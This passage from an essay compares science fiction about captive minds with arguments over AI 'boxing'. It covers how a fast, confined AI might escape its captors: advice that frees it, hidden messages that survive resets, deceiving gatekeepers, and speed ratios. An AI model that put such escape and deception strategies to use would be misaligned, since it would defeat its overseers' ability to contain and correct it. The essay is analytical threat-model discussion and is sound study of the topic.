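Cliff also says that if he doesn't do this, someone with worse intentions will. Dehghani asks how his project would stop that person from going ahead. Cliff answers that whoever succeeds first will be unstoppable, and that he doesn't intend to be anyone's slave. This answers her only if the first to succeed does become unstoppable and Cliff would be a better winner. The rivals in the story don't look like conquerors. One runs a clever search engine, another sells software that imitates the dead for their families, and Dehghani herself teaches robots to play with coloured blocks. In the hospital, Crace calls the coming war a fantasy and says he worked on the project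 because Cliff paid him extremely well.

Finally, Cliff promises that the new minds will be happy to be alive and grateful to their creator, because he can select for those traits. Dehghani suspects that he can't have beings who are both superhuman and as devoted as a dog. The plan also fails because Cliff hides his existence from nearly all the Phites until they reach the moon, so they have little reason to be grateful to him. When he asks one of them, Primo, for help on the grounds that he gave him life, Primo has already considered that claim and found it insufficient.

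Primo first asks whether Cliff shaped the Phites' history and stopped them having children. Cliff admits that he shaped part of the history, and that he stopped the births because the computer had no room left and many more Phites would otherwise have died. When Primo asks whether Cliff could have saved Primo's parents, Cliff says he can bring them back, but only when there is a bigger computer. Primo then asks why Cliff doesn't stop time for the Phites until it is ready, since they wouldn't notice the wait. Cliff admits that he needs them to build it, so the lack of room explains why they can't have children yet, but not why they must live through the wait.

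Primo concludes that Cliff was badly prepared for the job he gave himself, and that he could have waited for a better machine or left the work to his grandchildren. Dehghani, whom Primo has never met, holds nearly the same position. Cliff then defends himself by saying he needs strong allies for the war, and Primo asks, "You have no friends in your own world?"

### Captives who don't conquer

Yudkowsky made his captives human so that readers would start solving the captives' problem themselves. Egan's readers get no chance to do this, because they see Sapphire only as Cliff sees it, never hear the boosted Phites talk among themselves, and never see anyone plan an escape. Even so, Karen Burnham wrote in a review that "we can't help but cheer" when the Phites find their own way out. *BSFA nominee*, a page on the story from the British Science Fiction Association's magazine, Vector, reprints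 her review with several others. A writer can evidently put readers on the side of captives who aren't human if the captor behaves badly enough.

Readers of "That Alien Message" watch the plan from inside and can judge whether it would work, while "Crystal Nights" shows them what a captor would see: a day of excellent results followed by an explosion. Egan's version is therefore less informative about whether a captive could escape, but it better shows how little warning there might be.

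The Phites also get more help in learning about their captor than Yudkowsky's humanity, which has to work out from a few pictures that it is living in a simulation. Primo guesses that a computer might contain a world, but Cliff then confirms that one does and gives the Phites a laboratory to study the physics outside. So "Crystal Nights" offers little support for the idea that a mind can infer a lot from very little data.

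The Phites want something different from the humans in Yudkowsky's story, who by the end have tricked their captors and can act in the captors' world with their own tools. The Phites want children, and a place where nobody else decides whether they may have them. They use Cliff's laboratory for about a day and then leave. Egan doesn't say whether they know that anyone is near enough to get burned. They aren't running from a threat. According to Burnham's review, Cliff warns them that he will have to destroy them and start over if they don't help, but in the story Cliff says nothing like that to Primo.

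This ending is gentler than those of most stories about escaped AI, but Cliff's boxing has still failed completely. He has lost his captives and three crystals worth about half a billion dollars each, and nothing he knew about the Phites led him to expect their escape.

### Reception

"Crystal Nights" was nominated for the British Science Fiction Association's award, and both Gardner Dozois and Jonathan Strahan chose it for their anthologies of the year's best science fiction. Reviewers on the Vector page mostly admired the invented world and the ethical argument, but many found Cliff unconvincing. Burnham doubted that anyone so unstable could run a billion-dollar company, and a reviewer named Martin thought Cliff ruined the story. SF Encyclopedia's *Egan, Greg* makes a similar criticism of Egan's earlier work, in which explaining a concept tended to come before character.

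Egan answered this kind of complaint in David Conyers's 2009 interview for Albedo One. He said that some readers can't believe in a person who cares more about scientific ideas than about anything else, although the history of science is full of such people. But his answer doesn't really apply to Cliff, who is less interested in ideas than in winning.

Matt, a commenter at Vector, had a more interesting objection. Cliff starts from a position that isn't absurd and discovers how bad it was only after he has done unforgivable harm, which could happen to other people too. But the ending shows him learning nothing, which makes it easy to dismiss him as a lunatic and assume that no sensible person would make his mistakes. The criticism is fair, because the most useful parts of the story for thinking about boxing are the ones where Cliff's next step looks reasonable.

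The Vector reviewer who hosted the discussion thought the story's passion about the rights of artificial minds was its greatest virtue, but found on a second reading that the Thought Police were not explained well enough. Egan writes that they identified and nurtured the seeds of science, but doesn't say how. The omission matters because Cliff's control over the Phites' culture depends on this process.

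The longest argument was about whether the Phites can suffer. A commenter named Abigail said Egan had simply assumed they can. She thought animals evolved pain because they have no other way to tell that they are doing badly. Since a program can check its score, she saw no reason for pain to appear in Sapphire. Others replied that the Phites don't have scores. They have simulated bodies and brains, and they live or die by the physics of their world, as animals do in ours. Another commenter, Ted, added that a line of code can compare two numbers without understanding them. He argued that a creature that really understood its score would need a vast amount of such code, and that something like pain would probably appear long before that.

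The replies fit the text better than the objection does, since Egan mentions the Phites' brains several times and never mentions a score. They don't prove that a simulated creature can feel anything, which philosophers still dispute. Abigail also called the escape "an entirely human act", just what any of us would try. A commenter named Simen answered that nobody in the story knows how the boosted Phites think, because the humans understand only what the boosted choose to explain. Both have a point. Cliff bred the Phites in a world where parents sculpt their young, so Egan has at least given them a reason to want children, but Cliff never finds out what else they wanted.

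### Egan's own views

Egan had made Dehghani's argument under his own name a year earlier. In March 2007 he wrote in *The Dust Theory*, a page of answers to questions about his 1994 novel *Permutation City*, that his biggest regret about the book was its uncritical treatment of letting intelligent life evolve inside a computer. He had since realised that anyone who did this would have to be "utterly morally bankrupt", because billions of creatures would suffer and die along the way. If people made the first AI like that, he wrote, it would have every right to despise them. He doesn't mention "Crystal Nights" there, but the story is plainly about the same wrong.

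Egan had already raised this worry in a 1998 interview with Marisa O'Keeffe for the online magazine noise!, where he said that people might create conscious software without knowing it and make it suffer greatly. He also expected that some people would be as hard to convince about such software as others are about animals. Cliff also hopes that a creator can make his creations content. In io9's *Greg Egan Talks Upcoming Books And The Potential Downsides Of Artificial Intelligence*, Egan called making a new kind of intelligence that is happy with its place in the world "an incredibly daunting prospect".

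Egan is just as critical of the idea that a superhuman AI is about to take over the world. Russell Blackford interviewed him in 2008, the same year as the story, according to Blackford's blog post *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009). The Australian magazine Aurealis published the interview in August 2009. Transhumanists want to use technology to go beyond the present limits of human bodies and minds, and Egan is amazed that some of them want to hand the planet to a benign superintelligent AI as soon as possible, mainly so that a hostile one doesn't enslave everybody first. The plan depends on a "seed AI", a program that can repeatedly rewrite itself to become more intelligent. Egan grants that this breaks no law of physics, but says that people who think it overwhelmingly likely are "waving their hands at close to the speed of light".

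Cliff hurries for much the same reason as the people Egan describes, since he too talks of a race between godhood and enslavement. Dehghani mocks this, saying that the modern version of Pascal's Wager is to suck up to as many transhumanists as possible in case one of them turns into God. Some years later, someone who was apparently Egan posted a comment under his name accusing Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom of inventing probabilities for immensely unlikely scenarios until their own projects came out as the best use of anyone's money. When asked about charities, Egan also said he did not believe in an "existential threat" from AI. His 2010 novel *Zendegi* mocks similar people. The title of an online post about the novel, *Greg Egan disses stand-ins for Overcoming Bias, SIAI in new book*, names the blog that first ran "That Alien Message" and the institute that Yudkowsky worked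 for. A reviewer quoted there found the satire mild and rather feeble.

Egan also told Blackford that human minds have already crossed a threshold that makes them, in a sense, equal to any other reasoning being. He compared this with his 1988 home computer, which could run any calculation his 2008 one could if he had the patience to keep swapping floppy disks. Aliens with a billion years' start might think faster and know more, but he believes that people with enough patience and a very large notebook could understand whatever they had to say.

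This seems to conflict with the story, in which a team of linguists fails to learn a language from creatures that began as digital crabs, but Cliff allows the team only six months, and Crace later expects human physicists to catch up with the Phites within decades. Egan himself notes an exception to his comparison. The old computer could not have responded to outside events in real time, as Cliff needed to do on the evening the Phites left.

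## Other stories that reverse the roles or come close

"That Alien Message" and "Crystal Nights" differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which feature makes a reader expect the captive to win. Other writers have changed some of these features separately, though never while holding the rest fixed, as turning one of Hofstadter's knobs would require. The most useful cases are Theodore Sturgeon's "Microcosmic God" (1941), Stanisław Lem's "The Seventh Sally" (1965) and *His Master's Voice* (1968), Robert Forward's *Dragon's Egg* (1980), Egan's *Permutation City* (1994) and Vernor Vinge's "The Cookie Monster" (2003). Only Vinge's story fully reverses the roles. In the others, the reader mostly shares the makers' or observers' point of view, or there is no captor.

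| Story | Who is confined | Who is faster | What they learn | Do they get out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Microcosmic God" | Tiny creatures bred in a laboratory | The creatures | What their maker wants, because he tells them | No, and they don't try |
| "The Seventh Sally" | The subjects of a toy kingdom | Lem makes little of speed | Enough to overthrow their king | Yes, out of the reader's sight |
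| *His Master's Voice* | Nobody, as far as the senders are concerned | Unknown | Almost nothing for certain | There is no box |
| *Dragon's Egg* | Nobody | The inhabitants of a neutron star, about a million times | Human science, and then far more | There is no box |
| *Permutation City* | Insect-like beings in a simulated world | The beings, for most of their history | Their own physics, but not the truth about their makers | No, but their makers have to flee |
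| "The Cookie Monster" | Copies of human workers | The copies | That they are copies, and who runs them | Not by the end |

### A message that people fail to read

One early commenter took *That Alien Message* for a summary of Lem's *His Master's Voice*, and another remarked that the novel's attempt at decoding has a completely different outcome. The novel's narrator, the mathematician Peter Hogarth, writes a memoir of a secret American project in the desert. Scientists have accidentally found a pattern in a stream of neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything. In a passage that Culture.pl quotes, the sequence repeats exactly every 416 hours, 11 minutes and 23 seconds, or a little over seventeen days. Its redundancy is "probably zero", so apart from the repetition it looks like noise.

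That property explains much of the difference between the two stories. Yudkowsky's decoders work out the width of the grid from the resemblance between neighbouring cells, which Lem's signal lacks. Lem's scientists also couldn't use the test in which students see an eighth of the grid and predict the rest, because it only works if one part of a signal helps to predict another. They might still recognise a correct decoding because it turns the noise into something orderly, but nobody knows what kind of order to look for. Waiting won't help them either, because Yudkowsky's physicists needed a second grid to rule out the automaton theory, and Lem's signal only repeats itself.

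Hogarth joins the project after about a year of failed attempts. In an extract on Lem.pl, the author's official site, the project hands him a thick volume of zeros and ones and tells him only that each unit of the code has nine signs. His friends on the project avoid telling him how anyone else has attacked the problem, which puts him in the position of Yudkowsky's students. He begins by asking what the senders could usefully have sent. A language would mean nothing outside the civilisation that made it. Pure mathematics is true whatever the world is like, so it could announce only that somebody exists. Instructions for building an object would assume a particular technology, and there are infinitely many ways to describe an object.

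He wonders why the signal has no pauses, since pauses would have made it much easier to recognise as artificial. Perhaps their absence signifies that the message has no proper beginning or end, so a reader can start anywhere.

Hogarth soon has a bigger success. According to Vannatta (2022), in *His Master's Voice by Stanisław Lem*, he seems to prove that the pattern describes a phenomenon and isn't, say, a greeting. He later admits that this accomplished very little. Other scientists have already used the signal to make an organic slime, nicknamed "frog eggs", that defies some laws of nature. A biologist named Romney finds that the neutrino stream makes certain large biological molecules more resistant to decay. Hogarth comes to believe that a benevolent civilisation is sowing life across the universe.

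The slime then appears to have a terrible military use, since it might let someone set off an explosion at a great distance. Hogarth and a colleague, Donald Prothero, study this in secret until the Pentagon finds out and takes over. The weapon doesn't work, because the explosion's location gets harder to control as the distance to the target grows. New theories about the signal keep appearing, and Ćirković (2021) points out in *Voice of the (SF) Master* that one of the last attributes it to a natural astrophysical process, with no senders. The careful thinkers in Yudkowsky's story who object to the word "message" raise a similar doubt.

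The scientists can use the signal without being able to read it. In the opening chapter, which appears on Barnes & Noble's *His Master's Voice* (2020) page, Hogarth says that ants that find a dead philosopher may also make good use of him. He complains that the official histories list all the new physics and biology but leave what remains unknown to the footnotes, even though "we did not get as far as the entrance".

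### Why Lem's scientists fail

One explanation is that the senders are too far above their readers. A passage from Lem's *His Master's Voice*, reproduced on his official site, compares two ways of communicating across time. Modern scholars can learn more from an ancient Egyptian object than its makers knew, including that a hormonal disorder caused Amenhotep's deformed jaw. But an Egyptian of Amenhotep's time couldn't read a letter written today, because he wouldn't know the language or have the concepts.

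If this is right, the two stories are compatible. Yudkowsky's captives are cleverer than the senders and can read them easily, whereas Lem's scientists, who are probably far behind the senders, can't. The comparison with Egypt is a little unfair, because a patient teacher could give an Egyptian the missing concepts, and Yudkowsky's aliens do try to teach. Still, the comparison suggests that Hogarth is more like a captor than a captive. Cliff's linguists in "Crystal Nights" spend six months on a language invented by cleverer minds, and get about as far as Hogarth does. Anyone who plans to keep a superior mind safe by reading what it writes should find Lem's novel more worrying than Yudkowsky's story.

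Lem also puts some of the blame on the scientists. Oramus, in *The Two Cultures Revisited* (2019), describes a project full of overspecialised people who can't talk to one another, with constant friction between the humanists and the natural scientists. Hogarth is amazed that the linguists can't even agree on what a phoneme is. He compares the message to a Rorschach test, in which people reveal something about themselves by describing inkblots. Vannatta, who is harder on Hogarth than on his colleagues, thinks Hogarth contributes nothing of value and points out that the theory of the benevolent senders rests entirely on Romney's research.

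Yudkowsky's civilisation has none of these troubles. Its specialists cooperate for decades, the doubters are polite, and no army takes an interest in beings who can make the stars flicker. Hogarth remarks early on that "information at second hand always gives an impression of tidiness", and readers of "That Alien Message" get only a second-hand summary of its research. This tidiness is a weakness of the story, although faster minds would also have more time to settle their quarrels.

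Neither story can show how easily a real message could be decoded, since Lem deliberately made his hard to read and Yudkowsky deliberately made his easy. But Lem's version exposes three assumptions that Yudkowsky's readers may not notice they have accepted: the data are repetitive, more keep coming, and the senders aren't cleverer than the people decoding them. The first two are reasonable assumptions about an AI that watches video or reads human writing, since both are full of redundancy, and in that respect Yudkowsky's flickering stars are a better model than Lem's neutrinos.

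### Fast creatures that obey

Kidder, the biochemist in "Microcosmic God", lives alone on an island and is impatient with the pace of human science. He can't make himself think faster, so he breeds a species that does. His tiny creatures, the Neoterics, live and die so quickly that he can watch many generations of inventors at work. He sets them problems by making their world dangerous. For instance, when he lowers a ceiling towards them, they have to find a metal strong enough to hold it up. He also sends them written orders, which they treat as divine commands, and he kills those who disobey.

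Cliff does much the same thing in a computer 67 years later, but the Neoterics don't rebel or leave. They have nearly everything that Yudkowsky's captives need. They are faster and more inventive than their captor, they can communicate with him, and he is eager to build what they design. When a banker who has grown powerful by selling those designs tries to have Kidder killed, Kidder asks the Neoterics for an impenetrable shield, and they supply one.

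Sturgeon lets the Neoterics keep their speed and insight but in effect removes their wish to escape, and they stay confined. He gives no convincing reason why so many generations of clever creatures would keep believing in Kidder, so the story is not evidence that a captor could count on such obedience. It does show how much the usual ending depends on what the captives want. Because readers see events from Kidder's side and have the banker to dislike, they may hardly think of the Neoterics as prisoners.

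The Neoterics' obedience isn't entirely reassuring. The story ends with them and Kidder sealed under the shield, and the narrator fears the day they decide to take it down. They have never threatened anyone, but by then they will be far ahead of the people outside, who won't know what they want.

### A toy kingdom and its tyrant

In Lem's comic fable "The Seventh Sally", the robot inventor Trurl meets a deposed tyrant exiled on an asteroid. To keep him from ruling anyone real, Trurl builds him a kingdom that fits in a box, with subjects to oppress. Trurl is pleased with himself until he tells his friend Klapaucius, who is appalled. Trurl protests that the subjects are only tiny mechanisms that imitate suffering, but Klapaucius replies that a perfect imitation cannot be distinguished from suffering.

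The two friends hurry back to the asteroid to rescue the tyrant's subjects, who have already broken out, covered the asteroid with their own civilisation, and sent the tyrant into orbit as a moon.

Hofstadter and Dennett reprinted the fable in *The Mind's I*, where Hofstadter also described his knobs, and it is a good test of one of them. The reader never shares the subjects' point of view, and Lem doesn't show them planning their escape or explain how they manage it. Yet the ending feels right, because the king deserved it and his subjects had done nothing to deserve such a ruler. "Crystal Nights" has some of the same effect. A reader who wants the captives to get out will accept an unexplained escape, which is a reason to be careful with the stories that do offer an explanation.

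### Speed without a box

Forward, a physicist and novelist, set *Dragon's Egg* on a neutron star, the tiny, extremely dense remnant of a collapsed star. Its inhabitants, the cheela, are about the size of sesame seeds. They run on nuclear reactions instead of chemical ones, so they live roughly a million times faster than people. When a human ship arrives in orbit, the cheela are still far less advanced than its crew. The humans begin sending them an encyclopedia, and within about a day of human time the cheela have overtaken their teachers and learned to leave their star.

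Nobody holds the cheela captive, and they want nothing from the humans that they would have to take by force. In return for the crew's help, they share their own knowledge, locked so that people will have to make many of the discoveries themselves before they can read it.

Of all these stories, *Dragon's Egg* most clearly shows the effect of a difference in speed when the two sides are not in conflict. The crew lose their influence over events from one day to the next, and their safety then depends on the cheela's kindness. But the cheela have a whole star to experiment on, at their own pace. Yudkowsky's humanity has to wait ten years for each new picture, and a confined AI's situation might be closer to humanity's. Forward therefore shows that a fast civilisation could race ahead, but not that it could do so while confined.

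### Captives who are told the truth and reject it

The makers in *Permutation City* are software copies of human minds. They live in a city in a simulated universe started by the businessman Paul Durham. The same universe contains a much simpler world with its own artificial chemistry, where intelligent swarms of insect-like beings, the Lambertians, have evolved over billions of years.

Durham and a companion visit the Lambertians and tell them that somebody made their world. The Lambertians consider the idea but reject it, because they have found equations that explain how their world began without a maker. In this novel, a world exists to the extent that some account of it is consistent. The Lambertians' account is so good that it starts to override the rules on which the city runs. The city falls apart, and its inhabitants escape by launching another universe.

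The makers' defeat depends on a metaphysical idea that nobody has to accept outside the novel, so it has no bearing on containment. The Lambertians' mistake is more interesting. Yudkowsky's physicists prefer elegant theories that predict well, and so correctly conclude that they live in a simulation. The Lambertians have the same good habits, and the people who made their world tell them so directly, yet they conclude that there is nobody outside. A captive that learned its physics from a tidy simulated world might make the same mistake, which would help anyone trying to build a simulation box. But a more suspicious captive might believe the testimony, because it would want to explain how the visitors could appear from nowhere.

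### Workers who start again each time

"Starwink" (2019), a story of about 8,800 words by Alicorn, is a true reversal but not an independent case, because it adapts "That Alien Message". One reader complained that Alicorn had misunderstood the physics and that the aliens were only sending two-dimensional pictures of a three-dimensional world. Yudkowsky's original describes the objects in the pictures as five-dimensional, which supports Alicorn's version. Another reader recommended pairing "Starwink" with "Crystal Nights", as a similar story from the other side.

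Vinge had already written his own reversal, "The Cookie Monster", ten years after asking readers to imagine being locked up by slow-thinking masters. Dixie Mae Leigh has just started a customer-support job at a technology company when an insulting email arrives, containing details of her childhood that she has never told anyone. She and some colleagues go looking for the sender. Elsewhere on the site, they meet people who are sure it is a different time of year, and two copies of the same woman. They work out that they are all copies of real people, and that a professor is running them at high speed, over and over, to get skilled work done. He restores them to their starting state at the end of each run, so they don't remember it.

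The reader discovers Dixie Mae's situation only when she does, so this is as full a reversal as "That Alien Message". But Vinge's captor can restart the captive from a saved state, a power that Yudkowsky's aliens never use. Humanity in the 2008 story had millions of years to build up knowledge and plans, whereas Dixie Mae has one working day before she has to begin again, so thinking quickly doesn't help her much. Developers of language models similarly start each new conversation from the same saved state.

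Her chance comes from a flaw in the resetting. Earlier copies have hidden a message where the professor's system doesn't erase it, much as a website leaves a file, called a cookie, on a visitor's computer to recognise them later. The email was part of this. Each set of copies can therefore learn the truth sooner than the last and add something for the next. A reader who finds the aliens' defeat inevitable may be less certain here, because the copies' plan depends on the professor never finding the hidden file. They decide what to add to the message, and Vinge ends the story before anyone can know whether it will be enough.

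## Speed: what a captive gains by thinking faster

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) asks readers to imagine being confined to their house, with only limited data access to masters outside who think a million times slower than they do. He has "little doubt" that over a period of years, as the captive experiences time, the captive could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

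He was answering Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his ideas about nanotechnology, or building things atom by atom. Drexler agreed that superhuman intelligences were coming soon and would be a threat, but he thought people could confine them and safely examine and use their results. He had suggested similar precautions for nanotechnology. The Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* restates his proposal, from *Engines of Creation*, for a sealed laboratory in which a few cubic microns would count as a large space. (A micron is a thousandth of a millimetre.) To a machine built at that scale, a one-centimetre wall is like a wall kilometres thick to a person, and a spark of static electricity could burn the machine up instantly.

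A physical wall stops objects, but Vinge's prisoner can escape without touching it, by giving the masters advice that frees the prisoner when they follow it. The masters can't refuse all advice, because Drexler's reason for holding a captive was to get useful results.

Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), a shortened version of the same essay, leaves out the advice and says only that you could come up with "a way to escape". This claim is stronger but less supported, since someone with no tools can think about a locked door for ten years and still not get out. The longer version at least explains how thinking could lead to escape, though neither version gives an example of the advice.

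### A dog's thousand years

Vinge calls his prisoner weakly superhuman, meaning a human-level mind that runs faster. A strongly superhuman mind would be a better kind of mind, though he admits it is hard to say what one would be like. He asks readers to imagine running a dog's mind at very high speed, and asks whether a thousand years of living as a dog would produce any human insight. He clearly expects the answer to be no, but adds that rewiring the dog's mind first might change that.

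As the dog example illustrates, extra time helps a mind only with what it could eventually do anyway. Ordinary prisoners sometimes talk their way past ordinary guards, so weak superhumanity may be enough to escape Vinge's house. The people in "That Alien Message" are brighter than we are, but their hardware melts whenever they try to build a better mind, so they too rely mostly on time. Egan's Phites alter their own brains and then run them at full speed, which is close to what Vinge had in mind for the dog.

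Egan believes that human minds are already, in a sense, equal to any other reasoning being. In his novel *Schild's Ladder*, a "General Intelligence Theorem" similarly rules out strong superintelligence. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, objects that some people never understand linear algebra. With endless time and patience, they could simulate the mathematician John von Neumann by hand, following written rules on a very long paper tape, and they still wouldn't understand linear algebra themselves.

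A captive might be able to follow a plan written by a simulated von Neumann without understanding it, but a captive with a deadline can't count on finishing the simulation, even if Egan is right that all minds above some threshold are equal in principle. Yudkowsky uses a crude estimate of 10^16 operations per second for a human brain. At one operation per second, a person would need over 300 million years to simulate one second of von Neumann's thinking. The half a billion years in "That Alien Message" would be enough for about a second and a half.

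### Working out the ratios

A year is about 31.6 million seconds, so at Vinge's ratio a year in the house takes about 32 seconds outside.

| Speed ratio | A year inside takes, outside | A second outside lasts, inside | A day outside lasts, inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1 | 3.7 days | 1 minute 40 seconds | 100 days |
| 1 million to 1 | 32 seconds | 11.6 days | 2,700 years |
| 10 million to 1 | 3.2 seconds | 116 days | 27,000 years |
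| 60 billion to 1 | half a millisecond | 1,900 years | 165 million years |

Vinge's "period of years" is long enough for the prisoner to think of the advice, but much too short for anyone to act on it. At a million times the masters' speed, the prisoner waits almost two years if a master takes a minute to read a page, and 19,000 years if following the advice takes a week. Vinge expects a weakly superhuman mind to burn out in a few weeks of outside time, so it might last that long. But he also says that a mind whose capacity never grows would resemble a "repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years, which is only about a day of outside time.

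In *That Alien Message*, half a billion years pass for humanity in three alien days, so the speed ratio is about 6 × 10^10, or sixty thousand times Vinge's. If the ratio stays constant, the ten years between one picture and the next last about five thousandths of an alien second. The aliens are sending nearly 200 uncompressed pictures, or some 800 million bits, each second of their time. Their wide channel seems very narrow to humanity, which receives one bit a second with years of silence between pictures.

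The aliens' own physical work must take up most of their three days. Humanity needs only about 35 alien minutes to get onto their network and learn how it works. It then spends a century or so, about a twentieth of an alien second, on the aliens' equivalent of the protein-folding problem, working out the shape that a chain of chemical units will fold into. After this, alien laboratories have to make the molecules, somebody has to deliver the vials, and an alien has to mix them. Thinking faster wouldn't have sped up these steps much.

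This gives a way to turn Hofstadter's speed knob. At a million to one, the century of work would take 53 alien minutes, so the last stage of the escape would hardly be slower. But the million years humanity has before the aliens teach it to reply would shrink to about sixteen, with just as many pictures to study. At a thousand to one, humanity would have six days before its first conversation, and the century of work would give the aliens five weeks to notice something. The story's ratio is probably much higher than the plot needs, but a civilisation that starts with no knowledge of its captors seems to need one well above a thousand to one.

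Thinking faster gives the captives less of an advantage in "Crystal Nights." If the Phites think a million times faster than Cliff, half a day with his laboratory is nearly 1,400 years to them, yet Crace expects human physicists to catch up within decades. He may be right, because people will know that what the Phites did is possible and roughly what it looks like, which saves a lot of searching.

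In Egan's opening scene, Dehghani makes the general objection, telling Cliff that AI research is a maze and "there's nowhere that speed alone can take us". Cliff answers that he wrote a maze-solving program when he was twelve. She replies that it no doubt worked on small, two-dimensional mazes, but that in half a day she could design a maze it couldn't solve even on his new crystal.

A simple calculation illustrates her point. If every junction has two exits and the program has to try every route, each further junction doubles the work. A machine a million times faster can therefore handle only about 20 more junctions in the same time, and one sixty billion times faster about 36. Speed helps far more when a solver can check each step before taking the next. That is usually possible with a proof, but it may not be with a plan to deceive someone, because the captive learns only much later whether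 an early lie worked.

### Waiting for the world

Some early commenters on *That Alien Message* doubted that thinking could replace experiments. One asked how quickly the captives could learn when they would have to run new experiments and perhaps build the equipment first. Another said that you have to drop a rock and compare it with a rock you didn't drop. A captive that depends on its captors to run experiments or build equipment has to wait while they do it, and the faster it thinks, the longer the wait feels. Some common bacteria can divide in as little as twenty minutes, but to a captive thinking a million times faster than its captors, that would feel like 38 years.

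In "Returns on Speed", a section he wrote in 2013, Yudkowsky asks what separates the twenty-first century from the eleventh. His answer is time, which he describes as the chance for events to happen one after another. Nobody could invent the transistor until somebody had discovered electricity, however many people were available to help. Nerve cells fire only about a hundred times a second, so anything a person does in one second can involve at most about a hundred steps in a row. A computer can perform far more steps in a row. If people had talked without a break for 150,000 years, at one remark every five seconds, they would have made about 10^12 remarks, while a 2013 processor performed about 10^14 operations in a day. Yudkowsky grants that multiplying two numbers is rather simple compared with making a remark.

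He then considers the objection that fast thinking is useless without fast senses and hands, and accepts part of it. Particle physicists wait for accelerators, and doubling the speed of every astronomer would just make them "twice as frustrated about telescope time". Mathematicians, at the other extreme, wait for very little. Most laboratories shut at night so that their staff can sleep, and Yudkowsky infers that their work depends more on the researchers' brains than on the instruments, because nobody would leave an accelerator idle overnight.

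This is good evidence that researchers who never slept would get more done, perhaps two or three times as much. It is weak evidence about researchers who think a million times faster, because they would soon be using their instruments at full capacity. Yudkowsky also recognizes this limit. He expects that people would respond by investing in faster instruments, but that building them would still be slow compared with rewriting a program.

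He compares the delay to the late neutrons in a nuclear reactor. In the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi ran in Chicago in 1942, about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out late, and because of them the reaction doubled only every two minutes. If none had been late, the same rate of multiplication would have doubled it every tenth of a second, too fast for anyone to step in. The time it takes to build new instruments might hold back a fast AI in the same way.

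Yudkowsky still doubts that the wait would look long from outside. A superintelligence in the thirteenth century might take a while to make advanced tools, but laboratories today already sell custom proteins and own cameras that work in trillionths of a second. He imagines an AI that conquers the world in four days and complains that it had to wait "twenty thousand subjective years" for its proteins to arrive. Those figures give a ratio of subjective to outside time of about 1.8 million to one, close to Vinge's. The wait is long for the AI, but people outside get only four days' warning.

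The wait also depends on the size of the apparatus. Small machines can move back and forth faster than large ones, and chemical reactions can finish in far less than a millionth of a second, so some experiments would be quick even for a captive thinking a million times faster than its captor. Drexler's sealed laboratory would suit these experiments well, because the experimenter could use it freely and its working parts would be only microns across. A captor who gave a fast captive such a laboratory would remove the wait that made its speed less dangerous, as Cliff does when he gives the Phites theirs.

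One of Yudkowsky's examples has since been partly tested. He suggested that if an AI could predict protein structures by thought alone, molecular nanotechnology was "liable to follow very soon thereafter". In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved the problem for single proteins, and molecular nanotechnology hasn't followed. This counts a little against his claim, though he was imagining a superintelligence that would go on to use the predictions, and AlphaFold only makes them. AlphaFold also relied heavily on slow experiments, because it learned from well over a hundred thousand structures that laboratories had worked out over about half a century, but a captive with access to such an archive could use the results without waiting for the experiments.

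### Boredom, madness and long plans

Vinge's prisoner is alone, and a commenter on *That Alien Message* imagined Einstein alone too. If you uploaded Einstein's mind into a superfast computer and showed it one picture every ten years, the commenter wrote, "he'll just go mad and die". The commenter thought Yudkowsky's captives succeed only because they have a whole world to live in while they work on the message.

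Yudkowsky could accept this objection, since in 2013 he was still asking readers to picture a whole civilisation in the box instead of a lone spirit. The objection seriously weakens Vinge's version, in which one human mind has to keep going for as long as its masters take to act. An AI may not have to be alone either, since its developers can run many copies of the same program at once.

A civilisation has a different problem, because it has to keep the plan going across generations. If each of the nine places in the crew that runs the Earth falls vacant every 45 years, the hundred million people born into the crew take half a billion years to pass through it, which is consistent with the story's figures. No human institution has lasted even a hundred-thousandth of that time, or 5,000 years. Every member of the crew has to want the escape, and none can let the aliens see how clever humanity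 is.

Yudkowsky makes this easier by using clones known to work well together and giving them computer safeguards. An AI that controlled its own running could pause until a reply arrived and experience no wait, or return to a saved copy of itself if its goals began to drift. But a captive that skips or forgets the wait also loses the thinking time that was supposed to be its advantage.

Captors might try to make up for their slowness by outnumbering the captive. Yudkowsky doubts that this works well, because he thinks science gains much more from an extra decade than from extra scientists. One of his examples is a 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov and a team of more than fifty thousand people, who discussed their moves online and voted. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. Yudkowsky adds in a footnote that Kasparov was apparently reading the team's forum, which he says weakens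 the evidence substantially. This does weaken the game as evidence about how well people combine their thinking, but it also makes the game more like boxing, because captors may lose the benefit of their numbers if their captive can read their discussions.

The captors could also slow the captive down, since it runs on their computer. But Yudkowsky suggests that if developers deliberately made a slow AI that was already using an enormous amount of hardware, they might gain no time overall, because any improvement in its methods would then take effect on all that hardware at once. He says he is generally uncertain about this, and the concern doesn't apply to captors who can pause the captive whenever they need to think.

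### The view from the fast side

In *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps*, Critch (2022) tries to convey the idea of speed without a story. For about twelve years, Critch had explained the dangers of AI to people who wanted a single account of how things could go wrong. When given one, they would think of a way to avoid it and stop worrying. So Critch began showing them a slow-motion video in which people stand almost still while a train comes to a stop. Viewers then try to imagine machines all over the world making decisions ten million times faster than people, who seem to the machines like plants or rocks.

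Critch tried the argument on about thirty people and showed the video to roughly half of them. Those who saw it seemed to spend considerably longer thinking of their own ideas about what could go wrong. The test was small and informal, and Critch judged the results. It suggests that the video gets people thinking, but as one commenter objected, a good intuition pump should also make their beliefs more accurate.

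The video shows the faster mind's point of view, as a reversal does, but nobody in it is confined and viewers have no plan to assess. Its numbers are also doubtful. According to one commenter, the figure of ten million comes from dividing a processor's billion ticks per second by a nerve cell's hundred firings, but a thought takes many ticks or many firings. Another calculated from the frame rates that the film slows the scene by a factor of only about 26. A third thought a ratio of a hundred to one was "totally plausible" and would still support most of the argument.

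Other commenters on Critch's post pointed out that thinking faster does not make an AI's body move faster. The energy needed to move something rises with the square of its speed, so making an ordinary drone fly a hundred times faster would take at least ten thousand times the energy. The AI would also have to wait for any people whose help it needed. One reply was that it could phone thousands of them at once and give each its full attention. That is a fair answer if the AI has a phone line, but a boxed AI may have only one gatekeeper to talk to.

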